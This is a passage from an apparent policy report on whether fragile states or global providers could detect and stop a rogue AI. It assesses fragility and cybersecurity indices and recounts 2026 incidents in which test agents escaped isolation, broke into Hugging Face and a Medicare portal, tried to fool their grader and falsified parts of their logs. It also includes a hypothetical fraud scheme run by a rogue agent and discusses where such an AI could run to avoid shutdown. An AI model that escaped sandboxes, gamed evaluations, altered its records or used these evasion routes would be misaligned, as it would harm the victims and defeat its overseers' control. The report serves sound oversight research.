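We can only infer what these methods could reveal about a misaligned AI. Satellites are good at finding large construction, and a big data centre needs a substation, cooling equipment and usually rows of generators. In a town with little electricity, it would also stand out at night. But an image of the building and its power supply would not show who uses the computers, or whether they run an AI model or a bank's accounts.

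Small AI installations would be almost invisible to outsiders. A server with eight of the AI chips that Nvidia sold in 2023 draws about 10 kilowatts, as much as five electric kettles, and fits in a back room. The heat sensors that found Darfur's fires would not detect it, because they are designed to detect flames and divide the ground into squares hundreds of metres wide. An AI system that used stolen passwords to run on a foreign company's servers would leave nothing in the host state for a satellite to detect.

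Traffic data might reveal more, but outage monitors mainly look for drops in traffic. Copying a one-terabyte model into the country at a gigabit per second would take a little over two hours and could look like an ordinary backup. At one megabit per second, slightly faster than Yemen's average mobile connection, it would take about three months. A slow network would therefore hinder the copying of a large model, but not a system that runs abroad and sends short commands. Encryption usually hides the content of these commands from monitors, but the cloud and AI companies that run the servers are better placed to see it. Security researchers might notice the machines a rogue AI had broken into, especially if it left a server open, as the hackers in Beirut did. Someone in the country would still have to answer the researchers' warning and disconnect the machines.

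## What fragility and cybersecurity indices measure

An outsider who wants to know in advance which countries could act on a warning of a new threat will probably look at an index. Several organisations score almost every state on its general fragility or on its preparations against cyberattacks and epidemics. The scores for Lebanon, Yemen, Libya, Sudan, Afghanistan, Ukraine, Russia and Iran often changed before or after those countries lost staff, records and networks, and sometimes improved despite these losses.

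### The Fragile States Index

The Fund for Peace, a non-profit in Washington, scores each country from 0 to 10 on twelve equally weighted indicators and adds up the scores, so the worst possible total is 120. The indicators include the economy, public services, refugees and the emigration of skilled people.

*Fragile States Index Annual Report 2024* (Turner, Haken and colleagues, 2025) describes how the index scores countries. Each year, software searches 45 to 50 million articles and reports from more than 10,000 English-language sources for hundreds of phrases, and gives each country provisional scores based on how prominent each problem is. Researchers compare these scores with statistics from bodies such as the World Bank, and follow set rules when the two disagree. Another team reviews the year's events in each country, partly because statistics lag, and a panel checks the final scores.

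The method therefore measures press attention as well as conditions in the country. A coup attempt produces thousands of articles in English, while the departure of four analysts from a financial intelligence unit may produce none. The statistics can't fill that gap if the state has stopped collecting them, as Lebanon had stopped compiling its national accounts.

### Scoring laws and plans

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency, publishes the Global Cybersecurity Index. It covers five areas, or pillars: laws, technical bodies, organisation, training and cooperation. Each is worth 20 points. According to ITU's *Global Cybersecurity Index 2024* (2024), governments answer 83 questions, all but one of which count towards the score, with "yes", "partial" or "no", and support their answers with evidence such as a link or a document. The score for each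 pillar is:

pillar score = 20 × (w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + wₙqₙ)

Here q is 1 for yes, 0.5 for partial and 0 for no, and w is the question's share of the pillar. Suppose a question about a data-protection law makes up a tenth of the legal pillar. A draft law would earn the country 1 point out of 100, and a passed law would earn 2. Hiring inspectors to enforce the law would not raise the score for that question.

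A group of 140 experts recommended the weights. About 90% of them worked for governments, according to ITU's *Global Cybersecurity Index 2024 Frequently Asked Questions* (2024), so officials largely decided how much each government commitment counted. If a country did not send in a questionnaire, ITU staff searched public sources instead.

ITU says that the scores do not show how secure a country is or how effective its measures are, and that the index does not record how governments apply their laws. Its staff also found that many countries had joined, or were joining, international agreements unknown to the official responsible for answering the index's questions. A country could therefore earn points for an agreement that this official did not know about.

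The National Cyber Security Index, from Estonia's e-Governance Academy, takes a similar approach, using public evidence that officials or volunteers supply. Its original scheme gave one point for a law, two for a committee, and two or three for a permanent unit, but an office with only two people left can still count as a unit.

These indices are useful as a checklist. A country without a response team has nobody to receive a report, and the ITU found active teams in only 139 of 194 countries. A team's presence on the checklist is less informative than its absence, because it shows only that the team exists.

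### Scores for the eight countries

The table combines the 2024 editions of the fragility and ITU indices with the World Bank's *FY26 List of Fragile and Conflict-affected Situations*, which sorts countries into categories without scoring them. The changes since 2019 come from Wikipedia's *List of countries by Fragile States Index*. Higher scores are worse on the fragility index and better on the ITU index.

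| Country | Fragile States Index 2024 (data for 2023) | Change from 2019 edition | ITU index 2024 (data from 2023–24) | World Bank list, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudan | 109.3 | +1.3 | Tier 4 (20–55) | Conflict |
| Yemen | 106.6 | −6.9 | Tier 5 (0–20) | Conflict |
| Afghanistan | 103.9 | −1.1 | Tier 5 (0–20) | Conflict |
| Libya | 96.5 | +4.3 | Tier 3 (55–85) | Institutional and social fragility |
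| Ukraine | 93.1 | +22.1 | Tier 3 (55–85) | Conflict |
| Lebanon | 92.7 | +7.7 | Tier 4 (20–55) | Conflict |
| Iran | 82.9 | −0.1 | Tier 3 (55–85) | Not listed |
| Russia | 81.6 | +6.9 | Tier 2 (85–95) | Not listed |

The fragility report published in February 2025 covers 2023, so it leaves out Sudan's nationwide blackout, the fall of El Fasher and the worst of the dispute between Yemen's central banks. The Fund for Peace (2025) lists no newer edition among that year's publications.

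Afghanistan is the clearest example of why the fragility index is unreliable as a forecast. The May 2021 edition, published three months before Kabul fell, gave the country 102.1. This was its best score in the seven editions from 2018 to 2024, though it was still in the "high alert" category. Under the Taliban, Afghanistan now scores better than the republic did in the 2018 and 2019 editions, probably because there is less fighting. Yemen's score also improved, especially in the editions after the April 2022 truce, even though its central banks, financial intelligence units and telecom ministries remained divided.

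Sudan's score rose by only 3.1 points in the year when looters emptied Khartoum's registries, compared with 27.3 for Ukraine in the first year of the full-scale invasion. Sudan's score was already so close to the maximum that it had little room to rise.

Ukraine is rated slightly more fragile than Lebanon. That is reasonable for a country under bombardment with millions of displaced people, but it is misleading about cyber defence, which Ukraine strengthened during the war. ITU's cybersecurity index doesn't make this strength clear either, because it puts Ukraine in the same tier as Libya, whose two governments don't recognise each other. That tier spans 30 points, so the two countries' scores may still be far apart. The same tier includes New Zealand, and another groups Liechtenstein with Sudan and Lebanon.

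Two cybersecurity indices rank Ukraine very differently. ITU places it below the top two tiers, which contain 75 countries, so it could rank no higher than 76th, whereas the Estonian index ranked it 19th in 2025. The indices cover different countries and years, which may explain part of the gap, but a reader could support opposite conclusions by choosing one or the other.

Russia's suspension from the international networks of response teams had little effect on its score. The other four pillars can yield at most 80 points and Russia has at least 85, so it must have earned at least 5 of the 20 points for cooperation. One likely source is an agreement on cybercrime among former Soviet states, in force since 2020, which doesn't replace warnings from European response teams.

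ITU asks each member state to name one contact person, so a divided country with two telecom ministries can give only one set of answers. Libya's or Yemen's score may therefore reflect laws that officials in half the country ignore.

### Lebanon, indicator by indicator

Lebanon's score on the Fragile States Index was 85.0 in the 2019 edition and 84.7 in the 2020 edition, which covered the year the financial crisis began. Over the next four editions it rose to 89.0, 91.3, 91.8 and 92.7. If every edition covers the previous calendar year, more than half of that increase came in 2020, when the pandemic and the Beirut port explosion also struck. In 2023 the pound reached its record low, but the score rose by only 0.9. By then, a civil servant's base salary had lost 98% of its dollar value since 2019, while the country's score had risen by about 6% of the index's scale.

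Turner and colleagues list questions for examining each indicator. The economic indicators capture Lebanon's crisis best. Economic decline includes inflation, devaluation and money laundering. Uneven development covers inequality, such as that between savers who moved their money abroad and those who could not. Human flight and brain drain covers professionals who leave the country. It would count an engineer who left the state telephone operator for a job in Dubai but not one who left for a private company in Beirut, even though the operator lost both.

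Among the political indicators, the public services indicator includes electricity, internet access and policing. It also considers whether the state favours privileged bodies such as the diplomatic service, which fits a government that protected its embassies' budgets and let its auditors' budgets collapse. But it measures what the public receives, and a tax office may still serve people at the counter after losing the specialists who spotted false invoices. The state legitimacy indicator covers corruption and the ability to collect taxes, so the registry arrests and the two-month halt in tax collection belong there. The human rights and rule of law indicator covers fair trials and political pressure on courts, but not whether a prosecutor acts on a report of suspicious payments.

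The cohesion indicators cover militias and trust in the police (security apparatus), political deadlock (factionalised elites) and hostility between communities (group grievance). Lebanon had problems in all these areas long before 2019, so they have little to do with the later loss of staff.

The remaining indicators mix very different things. The demographic pressures indicator includes whether a country has a system for controlling epidemics, one of the index's few questions about detection, but combines it with population growth, food supply and natural disasters. The refugee indicator reflects displacement into and within Lebanon. The external intervention indicator covers foreign attacks, but also military assistance, police training and dependence on aid. The American and Qatari payments that helped keep Lebanese soldiers at their posts would therefore make Lebanon look more fragile,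 and much of the foreign help behind Ukraine's cyber defence would do the same for Ukraine.

A single combined score also hides which part of a state has failed. IDOS (2025), a German development research institute, scores capacity, authority and legitimacy separately for every year from 2005 to 2024. Yemen scores badly on all three, while Russia scores low on capacity and legitimacy but better on authority. Separate scores come closer to distinguishing a state whose officials don't know whom to obey from one that can still give orders. They are still too general to show how well a country detects and stops new threats, because Russia's low capacity score doesn't reflect its banks' well-organised exchange of warnings.

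ITU's index would also miss Lebanon's losses, but for a different reason. It records whether a country has a response team, so a team that loses half its engineers still counts. Unless the scoring rules change, the score falls only if the government abolishes the team or evidence of it disappears.

### Health security and COVID-19

Researchers have tested health-security scores against a real event. The Global Health Security Index, first published in October 2019, comes from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, working with the Economist's research arm. It scores 195 countries out of 100, using public sources, across six categories that include prevention, detection and response. An expert panel set the weights for the first edition. In the World Health Organization's joint external evaluations, by contrast, a government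 invites foreign experts, who agree with its officials on scores from 1 to 5 in 19 technical areas.

Evaluations are closer to real conditions because experts visit and ask questions, but they go out of date quickly. The scores from the 2016 visits to Lebanon and Afghanistan describe health services before the Lebanese currency collapsed and the Afghan republic fell.

COVID-19 arrived a few months after the index ranked the United States first and Britain second, and both soon had very high death tolls. Najmul Haider and colleagues (2020), in *Epidemiology & Infection*, tested whether higher scores were associated with faster detection of the first case and fewer deaths. Scores on the index and the evaluations were closely correlated (0.82), but neither predicted these outcomes. Their correlations with deaths per million were weak and positive (0.31 and 0.37), so countries with better scores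 tended to report slightly more deaths. The risk of travellers bringing the virus from China explained much more of the difference in detection times than either score did.

The index's developers replied that it measures the tools a country has, which its leaders may fail to use. This is fair and fits the detection chain, since a minister may not act even when laboratories work well. But it also means that a high score does not guarantee a good response.

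A second reply is that countries with poor surveillance miss many deaths, and countries with young populations have fewer to begin with. Jorge Ledesma and colleagues (2023), in *BMJ Global Health*, used age-adjusted estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in a normal year. They found lower excess mortality in countries with higher index scores. However, a study of 177 countries in *The Lancet* (2022) had also adjusted for such differences and found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and infection or fatality rates. Trust in government and in other people was a better predictor.

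Ledesma's correction is persuasive, because recorded deaths make countries that don't count them look better than they are. But it is least reliable for the fragile states that matter most here, because where no working registry records deaths, excess deaths are estimated with a statistical model that relies on data from other countries. The scores therefore can't be used as a simple ranking of which countries will cope, but it is still unclear whether they contain useful information about Yemen or Sudan.

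No comparable test exists for cybersecurity. It would require a count of intrusions that does not depend on how well each country detects them. Countries with the weakest defences are the least likely to have such a count.

### What the scores leave out, and the nearest substitutes

None of these indices records what technical staff earn compared with their living costs, how many specialist posts are vacant, how long intruders go unnoticed, or how many of the reports an office receives lead to action. Some of this information exists for particular countries:

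- **Pay.** Lebanon's personnel budgets for 2019 and 2024 come closest, although they mix salaries with headcount.
- **Vacancies.** Lebanon's Civil Service Board surveyed posts in 2022, and the World Bank counted the people left in several finance ministry units. Ukraine has only a loose estimate of its shortage of cybersecurity staff.
- **Time to discovery.** The best figures concern outbreaks, not computers. Health officials have measured detection times in countries such as Thailand and Uganda, neither of which is among the eight. For computer intrusions, Albania's 14 months before discovery is a single case.
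- **Reports acted on.** Yemen's disease-warning system recorded how many alerts staff checked within a day. Ukraine publishes the number and severity of incidents its response team handled.

The evaluation of Lebanon's money-laundering controls comes closest to a useful model because the assessors rated the laws separately from their results. A combined score would have hidden the contrast between good laws and weak enforcement.

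Better data would also need checking by somebody who does not benefit from it, a safeguard that the Afghan police payroll lacked in 2021.

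## AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026, and who noticed

The companies involved and the Australian parliament published exact dates for two break-ins by AI agents in 2026, which most computer intrusions lack. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model carries out a task by itself, running commands and opening websites. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, was training or testing the agents in both cases. They broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets, and into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Both victims had paid staff and working networks, so the delays show how detection works under good conditions.

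| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents got in | 11–13 July | 18 June (19 June in Australia) |
| First to notice | Hugging Face, by 16 July | OpenAI, by 12 August |
| First to recognise an AI | Hugging Face, by 16 July | OpenAI, by 12 August |
| First to establish whose AI it was | OpenAI, with Hugging Face's help, 20 July | OpenAI, by 12 August |
| Victim learned whose AI it was | 20 July | 10 September |
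| Delay since the break-in began | 9 days | 84 days |

### Hugging Face: a victim that caught the intruder

In July OpenAI used a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had switched off safeguards that its public products use, and it meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another. The agents got around both restrictions. They logged in with credentials that other people had left exposed online, exploited weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems and took control of parts of those systems.

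The agents seem to have been trying to pass the test. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, and some of these were probably impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the set but 93% of those the agents discussed with each other. Hugging Face believed the agents wanted to steal the solutions, according to its technical timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

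Outside investigators reached a slightly different conclusion, that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the records on behalf of METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

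Hugging Face noticed the intrusion through its own monitoring, which uses a language model to separate serious security signals from routine ones. The company announced on 16 July, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), that "an autonomous AI agent system" had carried out the whole attack. It based this conclusion on a log of more than 17,000 events, but did not know which model was involved or who was running it.

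Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator studying attack commands from an attacker. It switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers, and says it finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Few victims could have done the same. Even Hugging Face later changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that weekend alerts had previously taken longer to reach anyone.

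### What OpenAI had already seen

OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop its agents. Its own report gives this sequence:

- **26 May.** Agents reached the internet without permission. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent doing so and exchanging messages with others.
- **27 June.** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.
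- **5 July.** After an outage, responders found that agents had taken over an internal software server. They took it offline and rebuilt it.
- **7 July.** OpenAI resumed the tests. Agents reached the internet by another route the next day.
- **17 July.** Having read Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data.
- **19 July.** Another alert led responders to stop the tests that were running.
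- **20 July.** Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and contacted the company again.

Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the software developer Willison (2026) identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI learned it was responsible. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. Each company therefore had part of the evidence, and OpenAI might have taken longer to make the connection if Hugging Face had noticed nothing.

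The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the break-in. Staff saw the activity, reported it and identified the test that caused it, but nobody authorised a halt. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not then understand the significance of the agents' messages to each other. Officials in Kabul had also failed to act on a correct warning, but OpenAI's staff had far less reason to expect a disaster, because an agent misbehaving in a hacking test could easily have looked normal.

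Stopping the agents also took time. OpenAI shut down all known work with the main model's family by 23 July, then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July. The company controlled the computers and had the legal right to switch them off, but it first had to find every copy.

OpenAI has since expanded a monitoring system that reads the reasoning its models write as they work. The company says the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI is judging the system on an incident whose warning signs it already knows.

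### The Medicare portal: 84 days

The agent's task in the Australian case was to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in parliament, reports that the agent failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then retrieved public and non-public data from the Medicare statistics portal. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information.

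Services Australia, which runs Medicare, has a round-the-clock security centre but learned of the break-in only from OpenAI. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the breach was "not super-sophisticated" and agreed with a suggestion that it "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

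OpenAI found the breach only because it was reviewing old training and test records after the Hugging Face attack. The Australian government was warned partly because Hugging Face, an unrelated American company, had detected its own intruder. If Hugging Face had missed the intruder, OpenAI might have started its review much later.

Once OpenAI knew, it waited about four weeks before it contacted the victim. Kwon said that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and conceded that it should have shared partial information. It then wrote to an address where members of the public can report security flaws. The Australian government needed several more days to pass the warning on:

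- **10 September, 2:42 a.m.** The email arrived.
- **11 September, 2:12 p.m.** Security staff found it during their daily check of the inbox.
- **14 September.** After a weekend, they began to check whether the flaw was real.
- **15 September.** They confirmed it. The agency also told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that summarises the Guardian's reporting.
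- **About 19 September.** The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of the breach.
- **22 September.** Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details, Bot Mutiny reports, although the original email had offered a briefing.

News of the break-in took about 93 days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI took 55 days to record the incident and another 29 to email the Australian government, which took nine more to pass the warning on. Monitoring that caught the agent in June would have saved far more time than faster handling of the email. But the nine-day delay would have mattered more if the agent had still been inside the system or had been after something more valuable.

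OpenAI's four-week wait was also fairly short by Services Australia's standards. An audit found that the agency took at least 50 days to report 117 of 165 earlier data breaches to the information commissioner after learning of them, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. The comparison is loose because the agency was reporting to a regulator, whereas OpenAI was telling a victim that might have needed to repair its system.

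### Later cases and the new reporting rules

Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training and receives an alarm if they use the internet in an unauthorised way. Kwon said this had allowed the company to tell the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*. The shorter delay, two days compared with 84 before, is the best evidence that the changes helped, but it is a single case and the 48-hour figure comes from OpenAI.

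By October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving misaligned agents. It was using about 7,000 specialised chips, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, to search its old records for more incidents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* reports that the review goes back to November 2025. The total does not show how many of the organisations had already noticed something, which would be the most useful figure for judging how well victims detect these incidents.

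Other developers have disclosed incidents after similar delays. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced on 30 July that its agents had broken into three organisations, in incidents dating back to April. In September, Google confirmed an incident that happened during a test in May. Anthropic later searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for cases like the Medicare breach and told the inquiry it had found none involving Australian government websites.

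Ordinary code review can also stop an attack before anyone knows that an AI is involved, because it doesn't depend on who wrote the code. During runs by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, an open-source maintainer refused malicious code.

Australia's government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare breach in November. They include a new regulator and compulsory reporting of AI incidents within a fixed time, which the government plans to legislate in 2027. Until such rules apply, the companies decide for themselves whether to disclose incidents, according to the Czech trade magazine Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. Australian police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety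 standards and criminal penalties*.

### Who could tell that an AI was responsible

In both well-documented cases, the developer's records showed which company's AI had broken in and what it had been trying to do. Hugging Face was able to recognise the intruder as an AI from its own logs, helped by the large number of actions and its own expertise in AI. Services Australia noticed nothing, so the two cases do not show that victims usually detect an intrusion. A host state with fewer analysts than Australia would presumably depend even more on the developer.

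The developer's logs are useful only if the agents cannot change them. The ExploitGym agents tried to alter their own records because they believed the scorer would read them. Wijk and colleagues evaluated transcripts and found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of them. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw changed the logs its graders and monitors read, and that there was little sign of attempts to deceive human reviewers. These agents were therefore fairly easy to investigate once somebody looked.

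METR's investigation supports the account of what the agents did better than the account of who noticed what. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and read about 1,300 transcripts with the help of AI tools they described as often unreliable. They agreed that OpenAI could remove non-public information, and said it had removed nothing important without a note saying so. OpenAI's detection and response were outside their remit, so the dates of the warnings it missed come only from the company, though they are more credible because they embarrass it.

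Test conditions made these break-ins more likely than in ordinary use. OpenAI found that agents' tendency to attack computer infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when it added the instructions and controls used in its public products. The incidents were also easier to trace because the developer owned the test environment and had kept the records. A criminal running a copied model on rented computers would have no reason to search old logs or notify the victim.

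METR had also studied whether agents could operate without permission for longer. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) judged that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start small unauthorised deployments (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission) but could not make them highly robust. In June, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) added that the agents could not have hidden a sizeable deployment from an active investigation by the company. The July attack is consistent with this, because the hard part for OpenAI was deciding to look for the agents' traces, and it found them quickly once it did.

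METR also knew of no agents that had taken extreme action to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. The agents in July and the one in the Medicare portal were likewise pursuing their immediate tasks. One of the investigators nevertheless called the July attack a major warning shot, and possibly the last, in a personal essay on Planned Obsolescence, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. METR expected robust unauthorised deployments to become much more plausible within months of its first assessment, which it tentatively planned to repeat in late 2026. Any company could withdraw from the first assessment without METR telling the public.

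## Whether host states or global providers would catch a rogue AI

OpenAI's records showed whose agents had broken into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal, and OpenAI could switch them off. The Australian government did little to help with either. If most cases are similar, a country whose police and regulators have stopped working might be only slightly worse off than Australia.

The argument for relying on global providers is that every AI system runs on somebody's hardware. The developer may log what its model writes, and the cloud company knows which account rents a machine and who pays the bill. The owner of the chips can turn them off, a network operator sees where traffic goes, and a payment firm can freeze an account. Most of these companies have paid staff in rich countries, so a salary crisis in Beirut doesn't affect them. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher,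 2026) lists data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity supply as the infrastructure an AI would need to operate worldwide, and a collapsed state has little of any of these.

The argument for relying on the host state is that a cloud company cannot search a house, question a registry clerk or arrest anyone. If an AI system works through local people, machines or officials, only a local authority can lawfully act against them. Gruetzemacher accepts that to contain an AI spread across several countries, governments would have to either cooperate or violate each other's sovereignty.

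### One scheme in three versions

Suppose a charity uses an AI agent to register displaced families for food aid in a country like Sudan. The agent's developer trained it to maximise registrations and donations, and it has learned to charge families for a place on the list. The charity closes the project, but a copy that nobody knows about keeps running. It messages families asking each for $5, and pays a few local men, who believe they work for the charity, to sign up people without phones. Two thousand families pay every month, bringing in $10,000, but no food arrives.

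This case is invented, and much smaller than the catastrophes in most research on loss of control. The copy could run on a rented server abroad, on machines inside the country, or on computers it has broken into in many countries. The table lists who could see each trace.

| Trace | Cloud server abroad | Machines inside the country | Hijacked computers in many countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Payment app (fees), cloud company (rent) | Payment app (fees), landlord and fuel seller (running costs) | Payment app (fees) |
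| Traffic | Cloud company and foreign networks | Local network operator or satellite company | Internet providers, security firms and CERTs, each seeing a part |
| People | Families, camp elders and police, who can identify the sign-up men | The same, plus anyone who knows the caretaker of the machines | Families, camp elders and police |
| Power and hardware | Cloud company, among thousands of similar machines | Neighbours, electricity company, customs | Computer owners, if they notice anything odd |
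| Complaints | Camp committees, the charity, police | Camp committees, the charity, police | The same, plus the support desks that computer owners call |
| Who could switch it off | Cloud company | Whoever controls the building | No single body |

The argument that global providers would catch a rogue AI is strongest when the AI runs in the cloud. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) judge that shutting down an AI confined to data centres is fairly straightforward technically. Once the cloud company knew which account to close, the host state's collapse would not slow it down.

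But the company has little reason to look at that account, because it sees only a customer who sends messages and pays on time. The families know something is wrong, but their complaint has to go through a camp committee and then the charity to reach a company that neither the committee nor the charity can name. If the copy uses a model hosted by its developer, the developer might notice the demands for money. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found that detection depends on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking. They also found no clear threshold for treating an incident as an emergency. A $5 fee in a displacement camp would probably fall below any threshold a developer chose.

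After the account closes, the sign-up men still have the list of families and could keep collecting for themselves. Only someone with authority in the camp could stop them.

A rogue AI running on local hardware would have no foreign cloud company to notice it, but it would leave physical traces. Where the grid has failed, a diesel generator would burn roughly 70 litres a day to run an eight-chip AI server, so somebody would have to deliver fuel and the neighbours could hear the engine. Smaller models need much less power. Near Taiz, the Houthis ordered village elders to report on visitors, and elders like these might notice a house with such a server before any foreign analyst did. They would probably suspect a spy or somebody mining cryptocurrency, but soldiers who raided the house on that suspicion would still find the machines.

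Whether soldiers raid the house then depends on who controls them. A commander who takes a share of the money has good reason not to raid it, and no provider can overrule him. In Yemen, the engineers who could trace a YemenNet line work in Sana'a, while the house might be in Aden. State collapse matters most at this stage because it makes the machines harder to seize as well as harder to find.

If a rogue AI ran on hijacked computers, each computer's owner, internet provider and national CERT could clean up a small part of the network, and a security firm might recognise that the parts belong together. Barnett and colleagues think that finding all the machines could be "very difficult or effectively impossible", and that it is unclear whether anyone could shut down such a system. Even a fully working host state could clean only the computers on its own territory. However, going by METR's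 assessment of what agents could do in early 2026, this version is the least likely at present.

The payment account is similar in all three versions. If 2,000 people pay the same sum to one account every month, the payment firm can examine that pattern wherever the program runs. In Sudan that firm could be a local bank, whose app the central bank supervises, so a compliance officer in Port Sudan might do more against the hijacked version than any cloud company. If the families pay in cash, as most people would in Lebanon, investigators could find only the collectors.

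Late detection can make a rogue AI harder to stop. Gruetzemacher describes a short period in which a capable system has escaped control but still depends on a few identifiable computers. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of substantial resources before anyone detects it. A cloud provider that could have stopped a rogue AI in its first week may not be able to do so after three months, which is about how long several new disease outbreaks in poor or war-torn places went unrecognised.

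### Open-weight models

Developers of open-weight models publish the files needed to run them, so anyone with suitable hardware can use one without an account. The local and hijacked versions would probably rely on such a model, leaving the developer with no logs to search and no way to switch off the copy. Somani and colleagues note that people can also modify these models with little oversight, so the developer's tests before release may be a poor guide to the copy that is running.

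The loss is smaller if the copy of an open-weight model runs on a rented server, because the cloud company can still see the account and close it. Open-weight models also help defenders. Hugging Face used one to analyse its intruder's log after commercial models refused, and a response team in a sanctioned country could do the same.

Barnett and colleagues consider limits on open release technically ready, since a developer only has to keep the model's files private. They warn that once powerful models are public, it becomes very hard to prevent their use. Generous, Cook and Pruet of Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, point out in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025) that the United States cannot control what other countries release. A collapsed state has even less influence over which models reach its territory.

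### Checks on customers

Barnett and colleagues suggest that cloud companies, online financial services and freelance-work platforms strictly check users' identities, to make it harder for a rogue AI to acquire resources. These checks are relevant to the aid scheme, which needs a server, a financial account and workers. They would also give the cloud company a verified person to contact when it received a complaint.

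Current rules are much narrower. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. More recent measures mainly concern China's access to American chips. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires licences for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies based in China and some other countries, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). The House of Representatives has also passed a bill that would let the department require licences for remote use of controlled chips where that use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. Neither measure targets a customer who rents one server to defraud displaced families.

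Identity checks also depend on identity records. When a cloud company in Virginia asks for a Yemeni customer's papers, it relies on a registry that two governments use differently. A bribed clerk may have handled a Lebanese company's papers. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes additional checks, called "Know Your Agent", for AI agents that make payments. A firm would record who operates the agent, what it may spend, which instruction led to each action and how to revoke its authority. This would help a charity keep track of its own agent, but it would help less against a copy that no longer has an operator, unless payment firms refused every agent without a verified owner.

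### Rules on where chips are

Chip-location rules could help most when a rogue AI runs on local hardware. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) distinguishes between checking where chips are, who uses them and what they are used for. It examines methods that the US government, exporters or accredited auditors could introduce within about a year. If a chip sold to a company in Dubai sent a signal from Port Sudan, the manufacturer would know that somebody had moved it, but not whether it was being used for fraud or to manage a hospital's records.

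The Chip Security Act, a US bill, would require a way to verify whether exported advanced chips have been illegally diverted. The options include inspections, company statements and signals from the chips themselves, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that chip tracking was feasible. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

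In 2025, Barnett and colleagues rated location tracking built into chips as unready, without even working prototypes, but saw no technical obstacle to tracking shipments or inspecting data centres. Their view of location tracking and Nvidia's could both be right if Nvidia meant a simple location signal and they meant tamper-resistant hardware.

By early December 2026 the bill had the last approval it needed to be added to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, but Congress still had to pass the defence bill itself. The version that a House committee passed in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post by a writer with no legal background, notes that the text asks for "periodic" audits, which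 could be announced in advance.

Inspectors would struggle in a collapsed state because somebody has to let them into the country and protect them, as UN investigators found in Sudan. The bill targets advanced chips that smugglers divert to "destinations of concern", so it would not cover ordinary computers that a rogue AI hijacked. Barnett and colleagues also rate the monitoring of consumer computers as not technically ready.

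### Where providers have left

Some providers no longer serve the countries where the victims live. Avast left Russia in 2022 and can no longer protect home computers there, so their owners are less likely to discover that an AI has hijacked their machines.

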